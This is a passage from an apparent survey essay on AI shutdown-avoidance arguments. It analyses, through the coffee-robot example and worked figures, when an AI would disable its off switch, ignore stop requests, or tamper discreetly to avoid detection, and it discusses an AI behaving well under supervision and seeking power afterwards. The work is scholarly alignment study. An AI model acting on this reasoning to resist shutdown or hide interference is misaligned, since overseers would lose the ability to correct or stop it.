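Mild optimisation is different from low impact, which an agent might pursue as zealously as any other goal. Yudkowsky considers subtracting a penalty for impact from the broom's score, but finds it hard to say what should count as impact. If the penalty measures how far the world departs from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, an AI that cures cancer has a reason to make sure the patients die anyway. The coffee robot presents almost the opposite difficulty, because a crude measure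 of impact might barely register a jammed switch, which looks just like a working one until somebody presses it.

A more direct approach is *satisficing*, which means accepting any option that is good enough. The threshold has to apply to the chance of success, so that the agent may carry out any plan with, for example, at least a 95% chance of working. Capping the goal alone doesn't help, because "one cauldron, and no credit for more" was already capped.

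In Danaher's IEET summary, Bostrom answers that nothing guarantees the machine will reach a 95% chance of success by a route that people would find natural. Danaher is unsure what to make of this, since it involves so many far-fetched possibilities at once. Arbital states the difficulty more exactly. A threshold of 0.95 permits mild plans but doesn't rule out any others, because a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets it, however extreme the plan is. Building a second machine that maximises would meet it too.

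Whether the coffee robot disables its switch depends largely on the threshold its designers set. On the same figures as before, its chance of success is 0.9025 with the switch working and 0.95 with it disabled. If the threshold is 0.95, the robot has to disable the switch, because no plan that leaves it working meets the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, either plan will do, and the robot's choice depends on how it searches. If it considers ordinary plans first and takes the first acceptable one, it will probably get the coffee without disabling the switch.

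Suppose someone calls "stop" at the café door. If the robot obeys, its chance of delivering the coffee drops to almost nothing, which is below any useful threshold. A satisficer that reconsiders at that moment will walk on to the counter if it can. It would stop only if it had chosen the plan "fetch the coffee, but stop if anyone asks" back at the office, when that plan cleared a threshold of 0.9, and then kept to it even after it fell below the threshold. The threshold can therefore remove the need for prevention, but it doesn't by itself deal with non-compliance.

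### Choosing at random from ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a more careful version of the same idea, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action, for example the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps only the best fraction, and picks one of those at random, favouring actions with a higher probability in the base distribution.

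The method limits the chance of an extreme plan. If the robot chooses only among the best tenth of actions, which together account for 10% of the probability in the base distribution, each of them becomes at most ten times as likely as before. So if one person in a million would sabotage an off switch before going for coffee, the quantilizer would do so at most ten times in a million, even if sabotage were the best plan and a maximiser would therefore always choose it.

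Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the general rule, where *q* is the fraction that the agent keeps:

chance of an action ≤ its chance in the base distribution ÷ *q*

Keeping the best hundredth instead would allow sabotage up to a hundred times in a million. The same limit applies to expected harm. A quantilizer that keeps the best tenth causes, on average, at most ten times as much harm as choosing directly from the base distribution.

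Small errands suit this method unusually well, because people fetch coffee successfully all the time and an office can tolerate a robot that sometimes fails. The method has serious drawbacks for ambitious work. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* observes that a base distribution in which taking over the world is very unlikely also makes solving a quantum chemistry problem very unlikely, since people ordinarily do neither. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* doesn't expect limited optimisation to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution.

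The protection depends on the base distribution, though. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends its results about power-seeking to quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform, meaning that every option is equally likely. A uniform distribution contains no information about what people normally do, so it gives rewiring the switch the same probability as walking to the café. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. It also warns that designers can keep lowering *q* for better performance until the system fails, possibly quite suddenly.

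Repetition also weakens the limit. At ten in a million per errand, a robot that runs 10,000 errands has nearly a one-in-ten chance of sabotaging its switch at least once. The risk is much higher if the robot quantilizes each step rather than the whole plan. A route to the off switch might consist of six slightly odd steps, each of which a person in that position would take one time in ten, so that a person would take all six one time in a million. But a robot that picks from the best tenth of actions at every step will certainly take all six if each ranks highest when its turn comes.

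MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid the satisficer's trick of building a maximiser, provided the base distribution makes handing the job to a maximiser very unlikely. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own way of choosing when it builds new agents or improves itself. Both points can hold, because only the base distribution restrains the quantilizer. That restraint will therefore weaken as people get used to handing their own work to powerful software.

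Carey shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee on overall performance if an action can turn out much worse than its score suggests but not much better. If the unscored losses are limited, maximising or copying people is better. If both unscored gains and losses could be unlimited, only copying is safe, as *When to use quantilization* also explains. The coffee errand fits the first case fairly well, because a cup of coffee is rarely much better than its score suggests, while a sabotaged safety device could be much worse.

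Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The score given to the agents in each task differed from what the designer wanted. In pinball, it rewarded trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. Agents that maximised the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better by the designer's standard. One quantilizer, which kept the best hundredth, also clearly beat plain imitation of human play at hopping. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task covered by the theoretical guarantee. The agents had no off switch to protect, so the tests bear on extreme plans in general and only indirectly on shutdown.

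Quantilizers can also ignore a request to stop. Suppose that 99 people in 100 would turn back if someone called "stop" at the café door, and one would carry on to the counter. Carrying on ranks first because it gives the best chance of getting coffee. If a robot chooses again after the request, picking at random from the top tenth of these responses, it will ignore the request 10% of the time. If one person in ten would carry on, the top tenth would contain only people who carry on, and the robot would always ignore the request.

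## How the incentive changes between the start and the end of a task

As the robot's errand goes on, there is less of it left to protect by avoiding shutdown. LeCun made this point in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, as the first of five replies to the coffee argument. Once the robot has brought the coffee, he wrote, "its self-preservation instinct disappears", and you can turn it off.

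Even if the reply is right, the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown until it delivers the coffee. The reply is more reassuring if that reason is weak during the task and disappears at the end.

### The incentive at each step

Suppose the errand takes ten steps, and at each step there is a 1% chance that someone switches the robot off. If nobody does, its chance of success is 0.90 with ten steps left, 0.95 with five and 0.99 with one. These figures are again invented, and roughly match a 1% chance per step of an ordinary mishap, such as dropping the cup. As before, coffee is worth 1 and no coffee is worth 0, and for now resisting carries no penalty.

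With *n* steps left, the chance that someone switches the robot off before it finishes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. At the start, this is 0.096. Disabling the switch removes this risk, for a gain of 0.096 × 0.90, or about 0.086. If someone has already told the robot to stop, obeying means no coffee, so the gain from carrying on is the robot's chance of success.

| Steps left | Chance of success if nobody switches it off | Chance of shutdown before delivery | Gain from prevention | Gain from ignoring a stop request |
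|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| 0 (coffee delivered) | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Over the errand, the gain from prevention falls while the gain from non-compliance rises. Each gain is the chance of shutdown if the robot doesn't resist, multiplied by its chance of success if it stays on. For prevention, the chance of shutdown falls almost tenfold, while the chance of success rises by only a tenth. For non-compliance, the chance of shutdown is 1 throughout, because a robot that obeys is certain to be off. The gain therefore rises with the chance of success, which increases as less of the errand is left to go wrong.

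The last column assumes that a robot that ignores one request can't be switched off afterwards. If it still can be, with the same 1% chance per step, the gains follow the same pattern, at 0.81, 0.90 and 0.98. A robot arriving at the desk with the coffee therefore has slightly more to gain from ignoring "stop!" than one that is just setting out. Whether real systems ignore late requests more often than early ones would have to be tested.

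Disabling the off switch is most useful at the start because it protects every step that follows. With each step the robot delays, it runs another 1% risk of being shut down and has fewer steps left to protect. If disabling the switch carried a penalty of 0.05, the robot would do it with ten steps left but not with five. The same penalty for ignoring a stop request would never be enough to make the robot obey one before delivery.

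Prevention looks even less attractive late in the task if it takes time. Suppose disabling the switch takes one extra step, during which the switch still works. The gain is then 0.077 with ten steps left and 0.037 with five. With one step left it is zero, because the robot runs the same risk whether it spends the next step disabling the switch or handing over the cup.

This assumes that the risk of shutdown is spread evenly over the errand. Suppose instead that the whole 9.6% risk falls on the last step, perhaps because the owner only uses the switch when the robot returns. The gain from prevention then rises from 0.086 to 0.091 to 0.095, and the robot loses nothing by waiting. To predict when a robot like this would tamper with its switch, you would need to know when it expects someone to use the switch.

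### After the coffee arrives

LeCun is right that both gains drop to zero once the coffee is delivered. The robot keeps its point whether or not it stays on, so even a slight downside to resisting is enough to make it leave the switch alone.

Once the coffee is delivered, the robot is indifferent to being shut down. It has no reason to stay on, but also no reason to undo anything it did earlier. If it jammed its switch before leaving the office, when doing so was most useful, the switch is still jammed when the coffee reaches the desk. The owner can therefore turn the robot off only if it left the switch in working order, and until delivery it had a reason not to. Otherwise, the owner would have to repair the switch first, though the robot would at least have no motive to interfere.

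LeCun's reply also assumes that the objective is permanently complete when the cup reaches the desk. This assumption can fail if a maximiser keeps checking endlessly because it can never be quite certain it has delivered the coffee, but it can also fail in more ordinary ways.

The robot may still have a reason to stay on after delivery if success is judged later. Suppose it gets its point only when the owner tastes the coffee, five minutes after delivery, and the owner sends back 4% of cups. If the robot is still on, it can fetch a replacement with a 0.90 chance of success. Ignoring a stop request just after delivery then raises its expected score by 0.04 × 0.90, or 0.036. But if nothing the robot does can affect the verdict, it gains nothing by staying on, even if the owner takes a week to decide.

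The robot might also have to keep the result in place. "Keep my coffee hot until the meeting ends" sounds much like an order to fetch coffee, but the task lasts as long as the meeting. The gain from preventing shutdown still declines as the meeting goes on, but more slowly. If the order has no end date, the gain doesn't decline at all, because the amount of work ahead never shrinks. LeCun's second reply concerned open-ended objectives like this, which he thought nobody sensible would give to a very powerful machine without safeguards. But jobs with no natural end are common enough, such as guarding a building or keeping a website running.

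Finally, although nothing that happens after an episode affects that episode's score by definition, the agent may have a goal that covers more than one episode, such as delivering as much coffee as possible over its lifetime. Suppose it expects to get 0.90 from tomorrow's errand. If its owners scrap it tonight, it loses that 0.90 even though it has already delivered today's coffee, but it loses nothing if they only switch it off until morning.

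Scoring each errand separately doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will care about each one separately. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that very capable systems will probably develop some broad goals that people did not intend. Such a system would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and would seek power more openly once it detected that training was over. It would fetch coffee to avoid penalties in the meantime, so LeCun's reply wouldn't apply. But the broad goal, rather than the coffee task, would then explain almost all of its resistance to shutdown.

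### Discounting

Researchers usually describe how much an agent cares about the future with a *discount rate*, written γ (gamma), which lies between 0 and 1. A reward *t* steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value. Despite the name, a higher γ means that the agent discounts the future less. If γ is 0.99, a cup of coffee ten steps away is worth 0.90 of its full value to the robot now. That falls to 0.35 if γ is 0.9, and to less than 0.001 if γ is 0.5. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

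If disabling the switch takes no time, discounting shrinks the gain from preventing shutdown but doesn't reverse it. The coffee arrives at the same moment either way, so discounting reduces the value of both options in the same proportion. With a γ of 0.5, the gain at the start of the errand falls from 0.086 to about 0.00008, but a strict maximiser with no other concerns would still disable the switch.

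If disabling the switch does delay the coffee by a step, the delay is worthwhile in the ten-step errand only if the discount factor γ is greater than 0.99 raised to the power *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of steps left. γ must be above 0.914 at the start and above 0.961 with five steps left. On the last step, no γ is high enough. An impatient robot will therefore sometimes leave its switch alone when a patient one would disable it.

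The coffee argument assumes very little foresight. A robot that gave no weight to rewards ten steps away would have no reason to set out for the café. If it gets the coffee by planning ahead, its planning already extends far enough to predict that being switched off would make the plan fail.

The exception is a robot that doesn't have to plan. Suppose its designers give it a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress, so that it can do the whole errand with a γ of 0, considering only its next move. Disabling the switch would then gain it only about 0.001, by protecting the next 0.1 from a 1% risk. Ignoring a stop request would gain it about 0.1, so short-sightedness reduces the incentive to disable the switch much more than the incentive to ignore a stop request.

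But the discount rate matters a great deal for a job that never ends. Suppose the robot earns one point for every step that the coffee stays hot, with a γ of 0.99 and the same 1% risk of shutdown per step. Disabling the switch roughly doubles its expected discounted reward, from 50 points to 100. If it disabled the switch after ten thousand steps instead, it would still gain 50 points from then on. If γ were 0.5, the gain would be only about 0.02 points.

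### Theorems about far-sighted agents

The best-known mathematical results on shutdown avoidance are mostly about agents that look far ahead. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the original version of the counting argument that Thorstad answers with Dreamland. It defines the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible goals. If each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A room where the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

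Some of these results hold for every discount rate, but only in environments with symmetries that the paper describes as hard to satisfy. Roughly, the futures that follow one action must include an exact copy of the futures that follow the other, with different states in the same pattern and with the same timing. Shutting down puts an agent in its final state immediately, but the agent may have to walk down a corridor to reach any other state where it could stay, and that extra step breaks the match.

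When γ is 0, the agent has no incentive to keep its options open. It moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward. If the rewards are random and independent, every neighbouring state is equally likely to be the best one, no matter how many states the agent could reach from it.

The paper's general conclusion about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a γ of 1. That average depends only on the states the agent ends up in over the long run. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of long-run patterns of play. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including ones very different from the game's real score.

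If an agent earns one point for fetching a cup of coffee in a ten-step errand, its average reward over an unlimited future is zero, the same as if it had been off from the start. An agent that maximised its average reward would therefore be indifferent between fetching the coffee and not fetching it.

Once the coffee is delivered, shutdown would matter to the robot only if its goal also rewarded how it spent the rest of time. Suppose it could spend eternity in the office, in the café, in the lift or switched off, and we assigned rewards to these four states at random. "Off" would have the highest reward one time in four, so the robot would usually avoid it. But the coffee objective gives all four states the same reward once the cup is on the desk. The theorem is about preferences over what happens after the errand, and LeCun argues that a coffee robot has none.

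Turner and colleagues show that an action which strictly increases an agent's power when γ is 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. But they only conjecture that optimal agents with a γ near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also point out that learned behaviour is rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) partly addresses this by extending the results to a range of imperfect decision-makers, including ones that learn from experience.

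Thorstad argues that we can learn little about how a particular agent will behave by counting goals. Suppose you value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list allows many more swaps that favour crime. The number of possible swaps doesn't make you more likely to commit a crime, because you act on the values you have and could not easily have ended up with the others. Tarsney similarly argues that a theorem of this kind gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations if it relies on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment.

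### Goals that fit the training data

One possible answer to Thorstad is that we often don't know a trained agent's values, so we need a way to estimate what it is likely to want. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to do this by counting only the goals that fit the agent's training. A goal fits if everything the agent did in training would have been the best way to pursue it.

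One example is the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was at the end of every training level. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level fit this training equally well. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns an agent that can shut down or do something else, in a new situation from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. It assumes that no reward is negative, which excludes cases like the robot that loses a point every minute and would score higher if it were off. Training has placed no limits on the rewards of the states the agent can now reach, so swapping those rewards around always produces another goal that fits its training.

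Swapping two rewards turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, as in the counting argument of Turner and colleagues. The two are the reward for being off and the reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to if it stayed on. After the swap, the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on, or the lower one once by shutting down, so it stays on. If there are *n* such states, at least *n* goals favour staying on for every goal that favours shutdown. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals that fit the training data favour staying on, ignoring ties.

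The swap works only if the agent's discounted visits to the state add up to more than one, because the agent collects the reward for being off exactly once. If the agent takes ten steps to reach the state and then stays there for ever, the discount rate γ has to be above about 0.82. With a higher γ, more states qualify and a larger share of goals favour staying on.

Nothing in a ten-step errand meets this condition in the way the theorem requires. The robot reaches "coffee delivered" only once, at the tenth step, so the discounted number of visits is γ⁹, which is less than 1 for any agent that discounts at all. The robot still has a reason to stay on, because being off scores nothing under its own objective. That reason doesn't depend on counting other possible goals or on the robot caring about anything after the tenth step.

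Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal at random, with equal probability, from those that fit. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad challenges this assumption by imagining that you find someone's pet albino snake unattended. You have never been in this situation, but you know not to steal the snake because you have learned that stealing is wrong. If the assumption were true, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have learned nothing about stealing albino snakes. It would have at most a 50% chance of walking away, and that chance would fall with every extra option, such as using the snake to frighten children.

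Thorstad argues that this is a poor description of today's leading systems, which learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. An agent that has learned to comply with shutdown requests in familiar settings may well do so in an unfamiliar one, especially if the request is urgent and comes with good reasons.

The objection seems right about the random choice, and CoinRun helps to show why. The agent learned a goal that nobody intended, so the goals that fit the training data can include bad ones. But it learned to run to the end of the level, which was a simple and natural pattern in what it had seen, rather than an arbitrary set of rewards for places it had never visited. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice among their simplifying assumptions and invite others to test how likely it is to hold.

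Thorstad accepts a related worry as reasonable, that current training may give agents too little experience of shutdown requests. If so, a trained coffee robot's response to "stop!" could depend on whether the request seems to it more like the instructions it is used to getting from its owner or the obstacles it is used to meeting on the way to the café.

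## The reply that low stakes make the incentive too weak to act on

Until the coffee arrives, the robot has only a little to gain by resisting shutdown. With the figures used for Russell's toy problem, removing a 5% risk of shutdown is worth *pq*, or 0.0475 of a cup, before subtracting the cost *c*. Hardly anyone would sabotage a safety device for a twentieth of a cup of coffee. So you can accept that the robot has a reason to disable its switch and still expect it never to act on it, because almost anything would outweigh that reason.

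Gallow argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something that would be useful to it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve other ends, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take and the attempt could fail. Thorstad similarly separates Goal Realization, the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals, from Goal Pursuit, the claim that the agent will pursue it. Gallow complains that the phrase "will be incentivised" blurs the two, so people show the first and then assume the second.

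### Why a smaller reward changes nothing by itself

Suppose the designers try to weaken the incentive by scoring the coffee at 0.001 instead of 1. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.0009025 and disabling it is worth 0.00095, so a maximiser that cares only about coffee will still disable it. Utilities only express how outcomes compare, so dividing them all by a thousand doesn't change which option is best.

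Gallow's proofs use this fact. An agent's choices stay the same if you multiply all its desires by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each. Tarsney relies on it to put every utility between 0 and 1 without affecting the results. (AIXI was an exception only because the value of death stayed fixed at zero.)

An agent whose choices are partly random is partly an exception. In one common model, the odds of picking the better of two options are e raised to the power of the difference in value divided by a noise level. If the noise level is 0.1, a robot that can either fetch the coffee or do nothing will fetch it more than 99.9% of the time. If it can either disable the switch or leave it alone, it will disable it 62% of the time. Scoring the coffee at 0.001 brings both figures close to 50%. The robot then barely favors tampering over leaving the switch alone, but it also fetches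 the coffee only about half the time.

So the stakes have to be low compared with something else. The robot might risk something by resisting, or it might care about something besides coffee.

### The risk of getting caught

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Zador objected that people would retaliate. Suppose people notice an attempt to disable the switch with probability *d*, and always shut the robot down before it delivers if they do. If nobody notices, the robot has removed the risk of shutdown. Disabling the switch is then worth (1 − *d*) × *q*, and leaving it alone is worth (1 − *p*) × *q*, so tampering is better only when *d* is below *p*. If *p* is 0.05, the robot should leave the switch alone unless it has more than a 95% chance of going unnoticed.

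That is a demanding condition, but it doesn't depend on how much the coffee is worth, because the value of the errand appears on both sides and cancels out. The condition would be the same for a robot carrying a kidney to an operating theatre. The robot is cautious because *p* is small, since a ten-minute errand gives people little time to shut it down. On a year-long job with a 1% risk of shutdown each day, *p* would be about 0.97. If the robot would lose the whole reward if shut down at any point, it would tamper unless it was almost sure to get caught.

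The same calculation gives a very different result after a stop request. Obeying means no coffee, so ignoring the request has the higher expected value for any *d* below 1. Even if people are 99% likely to catch the robot and shut it down anyway, carrying on is worth an expected 0.0095 of a cup, compared with zero for stopping.

LeCun gave two more reasons to think resistance would fail. A machine's size and needs make it vulnerable to physical attack, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. He also thought a second machine built only to neutralise the first would win if it had similar computing resources. Both would push *d* towards 1, which is more than enough to rule out prevention. But even if failure were certain, a robot that had already received a stop request would only be indifferent between obeying and resisting.

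A robot with a single errand is also hard to deter because it has so little to lose. Whether it is switched off or destroyed, it loses one cup of coffee. Suppose instead that it cares equally about this errand and 99 later ones, that an ordinary shutdown loses it only today's coffee, and that its owners will scrap it if they catch it resisting. Tampering that helps only with today's errand is then worthwhile only when *d* is below 0.0005, or one in 2,000. Even after a stop request, carrying on is worthwhile only when the chance of being scrapped is below 1%. A longer future can therefore make a robot more careful, although the threshold for tampering goes back up to 5% if jamming the switch once protects all 100 errands.

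Tarsney proves a more general result. If one position lets an agent bring about a wider range of outcomes in every direction than another does, any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent to everything will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Tarsney thinks being alive will typically give an agent this wider range, compared with being dead. The theorem doesn't specify a threshold for the risk, but for a coffee robot in the position described above, the threshold is *p*.

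Zador's objection was mainly about killing people. He compared the killer coffee robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, a correct but unnatural and unlikely answer. The detection calculation supports him. Attacking the owner is one of the most noticeable ways to protect a switch, so a robot that can tolerate only a 5% risk of detection will rule it out early. But loosening a wire inside the switch might go unnoticed for weeks. The threat of retaliation therefore discourages drastic resistance much more than discreet resistance, and gives a robot that does resist a reason to hide it.

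### Other things the robot might value

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM who took part in the debate, thought it would be odd to build a coffee robot that could kill people or prevent its own shutdown without also giving it constraining priorities. In her view, a sensible machine would understand that coffee isn't important enough to kill for.

A small penalty is enough to outweigh the incentive. If the robot values the cup at $4, disabling the switch gains it 19 cents. A robot that counted interference with its switch as a 20-cent loss would leave the switch alone. Low stakes do help here, because the penalty stays at 20 cents while the gain from disabling the switch shrinks with the value of what the robot is carrying.

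The robot has to care about the right thing, though. A strong aversion to killing would stop it from attacking its owner but not from jamming its switch, since that kills nobody. To leave the switch alone for Rossi's reason, the robot would need to value people's ability to stop it, following rules about equipment, or not alarming the staff. Richard Mallah, another participant, replied to Rossi that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies face commercial pressure to use AI before it is safe enough. Rossi agreed that giving machines the right values is still a research problem. Designers might do better to write the stop request itself into the goal.

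Current language models do seem to bring many other values to a task without anyone listing them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad describes asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, but when Thorstad asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence for Rossi's view, but fairly weak evidence about shutdown, because the model was answering a question about an atrocity and wasn't carrying out a task that shutdown would interrupt.

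A robot's aversion to tampering may outweigh one coffee but not several. Counting tampering as a loss of 0.1 of a cup is enough to protect the switch on a single errand, but not if jamming it once would protect three errands, because tampering then gains the robot 0.1425 of a cup. Thorstad calls an extreme version of this "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so highly that achievable amounts of it would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown such agents are likely. But a robot would need only a mild version of the same imbalance to jam a switch for three coffees.

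### Whether instrumental aims are weak

LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much less strongly than built-in objectives. If that were wrong, he asked, why wouldn't non-social animals such as orangutans try to dominate others? In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the Scientific American article that started the debate, he and Zador had argued that AI never needed to evolve and so has no survival instinct. Together, these claims suggest that a robot would have only the weaker kind of motive for staying on.

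Before anyone asks a maximising robot to stop, its incentive to prevent shutdown is weaker than its incentive to fetch the coffee. If the probability of a stop request is *p*, preventing shutdown is worth at most *p* times as much as the coffee the robot expects to deliver. But an instrumental goal matters as much as the final goal when there is no other way to achieve the final goal. Someone dying of thirst wants to reach the only tap as much as they want the water. Once the stop request arrives, the robot can deliver the coffee only by staying on, so its incentive to stay on is as strong as its incentive to deliver the coffee.

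The orangutan example is also weak evidence. An animal that lives mostly alone has little use for dominance, so the example may show only that animals don't pursue what wouldn't help them. Elsewhere in the exchange, LeCun relied on strong instrumental goals when he pointed out that laws make people adopt subgoals, such as not stealing, to avoid punishment. He expected machines to be easier to control than people, because designers can change a machine's objective directly. But if laws work on people at all, instrumental goals can be strong enough to govern a good deal of behaviour.

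### What randomly drawn desires would favour

Gallow draws the desires of Sia, an imaginary superintelligence, at random, under three conditions. Her expected liking for every possible world is the same. Her actual liking for a world is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it by the same amount. And how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other.

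Under these conditions, for any two options, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. For every set of desires that favours disabling the switch by some margin, an equally probable set favours leaving it alone by the same margin. With more than two options, she can be more likely to choose some than others. If Sia can care about which option she takes as well as what follows from it, she has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each of *n* options. If she can only disable her switch, leave it alone or press it herself, the chance of each is at least 25%. With ten options, the minimum is only about 0.2%.

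Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, but suggests that this may not favour disabling the switch. Although disabling it settles whether she stays on, a running superintelligence could do many unpredictable things, so keeping her on may leave more to chance than shutting her down.

The bias towards having more choices later can work against survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if she picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

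Tarsney partly answers this reply. A living agent can usually do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it were dead, and it also has options that a dead agent lacks. So if an agent with random goals gives up nothing by surviving, it is more likely to choose survival than death. In Gallow's roulette game, by contrast, the agent has to risk dying to get more choices.

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic pressed Gallow on a similar point, arguing that the vast majority of random desires would make more control over the future valuable. Gallow was not at all confident about what would happen in the decision the critic had in mind. Gallow also explained that Sia's desires cover worlds where she dies early or never existed, so events could satisfy them without her. The backup coffee robot is an everyday example.

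The independence condition is doubtful, because an agent that likes a world with hot coffee on the desk will probably like a nearly identical world where the cup is an inch to the left. More importantly, we already know that the coffee robot wants to fetch coffee. But treating its desires as random can help show what a weak incentive does when we are unsure what else the robot wants.

Suppose that training has left the robot with some liking or dislike for tampering, equally likely to be worth anything from minus one cup of coffee to plus one. The coffee adds 0.0475 of a cup in favour of tampering. The robot disables the switch if the total is above zero, and the probability of that is about 52%. If the liking or dislike is never worth more than a tenth of a cup, the probability rises to 74%. If someone has already told the robot to stop, and it has the same liking or dislike for ignoring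 requests as for tampering, the coffee adds 0.95 of a cup, and the probability is 97.5% with the original range of minus one to plus one.

If the robot's other values are as likely to favour resistance as to oppose it, a weak incentive therefore leaves the chance of resistance close to even. That is better than certain resistance, but it isn't safe. Rossi's reply works only if those other values count against interference.

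### When resisting costs almost nothing

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a 2022 essay for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Katja Grace asks whether extreme plans are worth the trouble. Grace would like some good romance, and taking over the universe would help, but it would take so much effort and so many resources that the idea isn't worth considering. AI systems might find it easier, but it would have to be far easier for them before a laughable plan became the obvious best one. Grace calls this a quantitative empirical question. Grace also imagines AI systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share and never find that murdering everyone is the best strategy. However, these systems operate "within broad legality", so they already have the kind of constraint that Rossi wanted.

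Grace also argues that some tasks leave little room for improvement. Forks, for example, are perhaps 95% as good as they can be. The coffee errand leaves little room too. The robot already succeeds 90.25% of the time with its switch working, so no plan can gain it more than 0.0975 of a cup on average. Taking over the building would be worthwhile only if its drawbacks were very small.

Grace's reasoning is convincing about conquest but much less so about resisting shutdown, because the effort that resistance takes varies so widely. If the robot receives stop requests by radio, it can resist by not reading a message. It was going to walk to the counter anyway, so this takes no extra time or equipment. Obeying might even be more work, since the robot would have to read the message, put down the cup and find somewhere to park. A penalty for "interfering with the switch" might also fail to apply,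 because the robot hasn't touched anything.

Low probabilities are less reassuring when there are many errands. Suppose a fleet makes a million deliveries a day and its robots ignore a stop request on one delivery in 100,000. That is ten ignored requests a day, or 3,650 a year. A robot whose other values almost always outweigh the coffee could still ignore a request in an unusual situation, such as when a bad radio connection makes it think nobody will notice.

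A coffee's low value limits what the robot gains by ignoring an order to stop, but not the harm it could do to people. Someone might call "stop!" because they no longer want the coffee, in which case carrying on would do little harm even if it happened ten times a day, or because a toddler has run in front of the robot. If the robot cares only about the coffee, its incentive to carry on is the same in both cases.

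### When low stakes protect people

Suppose a robot counts either form of resistance as a $100 loss on any errand. The errand values below are invented, and *p* and *q* are 0.05 and 0.95 as before. The last column covers the case where nobody can stop the robot once it ignores a request.

| Errand and its value to the robot | Gain from prevention | Gain from ignoring a stop request | What the robot does |
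|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, $4 | $0.19 | $3.80 | Leaves the switch alone and stops when asked |
| Signed contract, $1,000 | $47.50 | $950 | Leaves the switch alone but ignores requests |
| Emergency medicine, $1 million | $47,500 | $950,000 | Disables the switch and ignores requests |

The reply succeeds completely in the coffee case, because the robot has a reason to resist but never acts on it. The contract case is more worrying, because the robot would pass a test that checked only whether it tampered with its off switch in advance.

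Low stakes protect people here because the $100 penalty is fixed. If the designers had set it at 10% of each errand's value, the robot would leave its switch alone and ignore stop requests on all three errands, including the coffee. The same happens if training teaches a robot to treat every task as equally important, since it would then fail to recognise that the coffee's stakes are low and value it as highly as the medicine.

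## The reply that uncertainty about human wishes removes the incentive

The coffee robot ignores a shout of "stop!" because the shout is irrelevant to its goal. Penalties and low stakes can outweigh its reason to resist, but Russell prefers to remove that reason by changing the goal. The robot would try to do what its owner wants, without assuming it already knows what that is.

On the 2020 slides, after the reasoning that ends with Tasering the customers, Russell gives a second version for a robot that is uncertain about human wishes. In this version, the human might switch the robot off, but only if it is doing something wrong. The robot isn't sure what counts as wrong, but it knows it doesn't want to do wrong, so it should let the human switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game*, which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, turns this reasoning into a theorem.

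### How the game works

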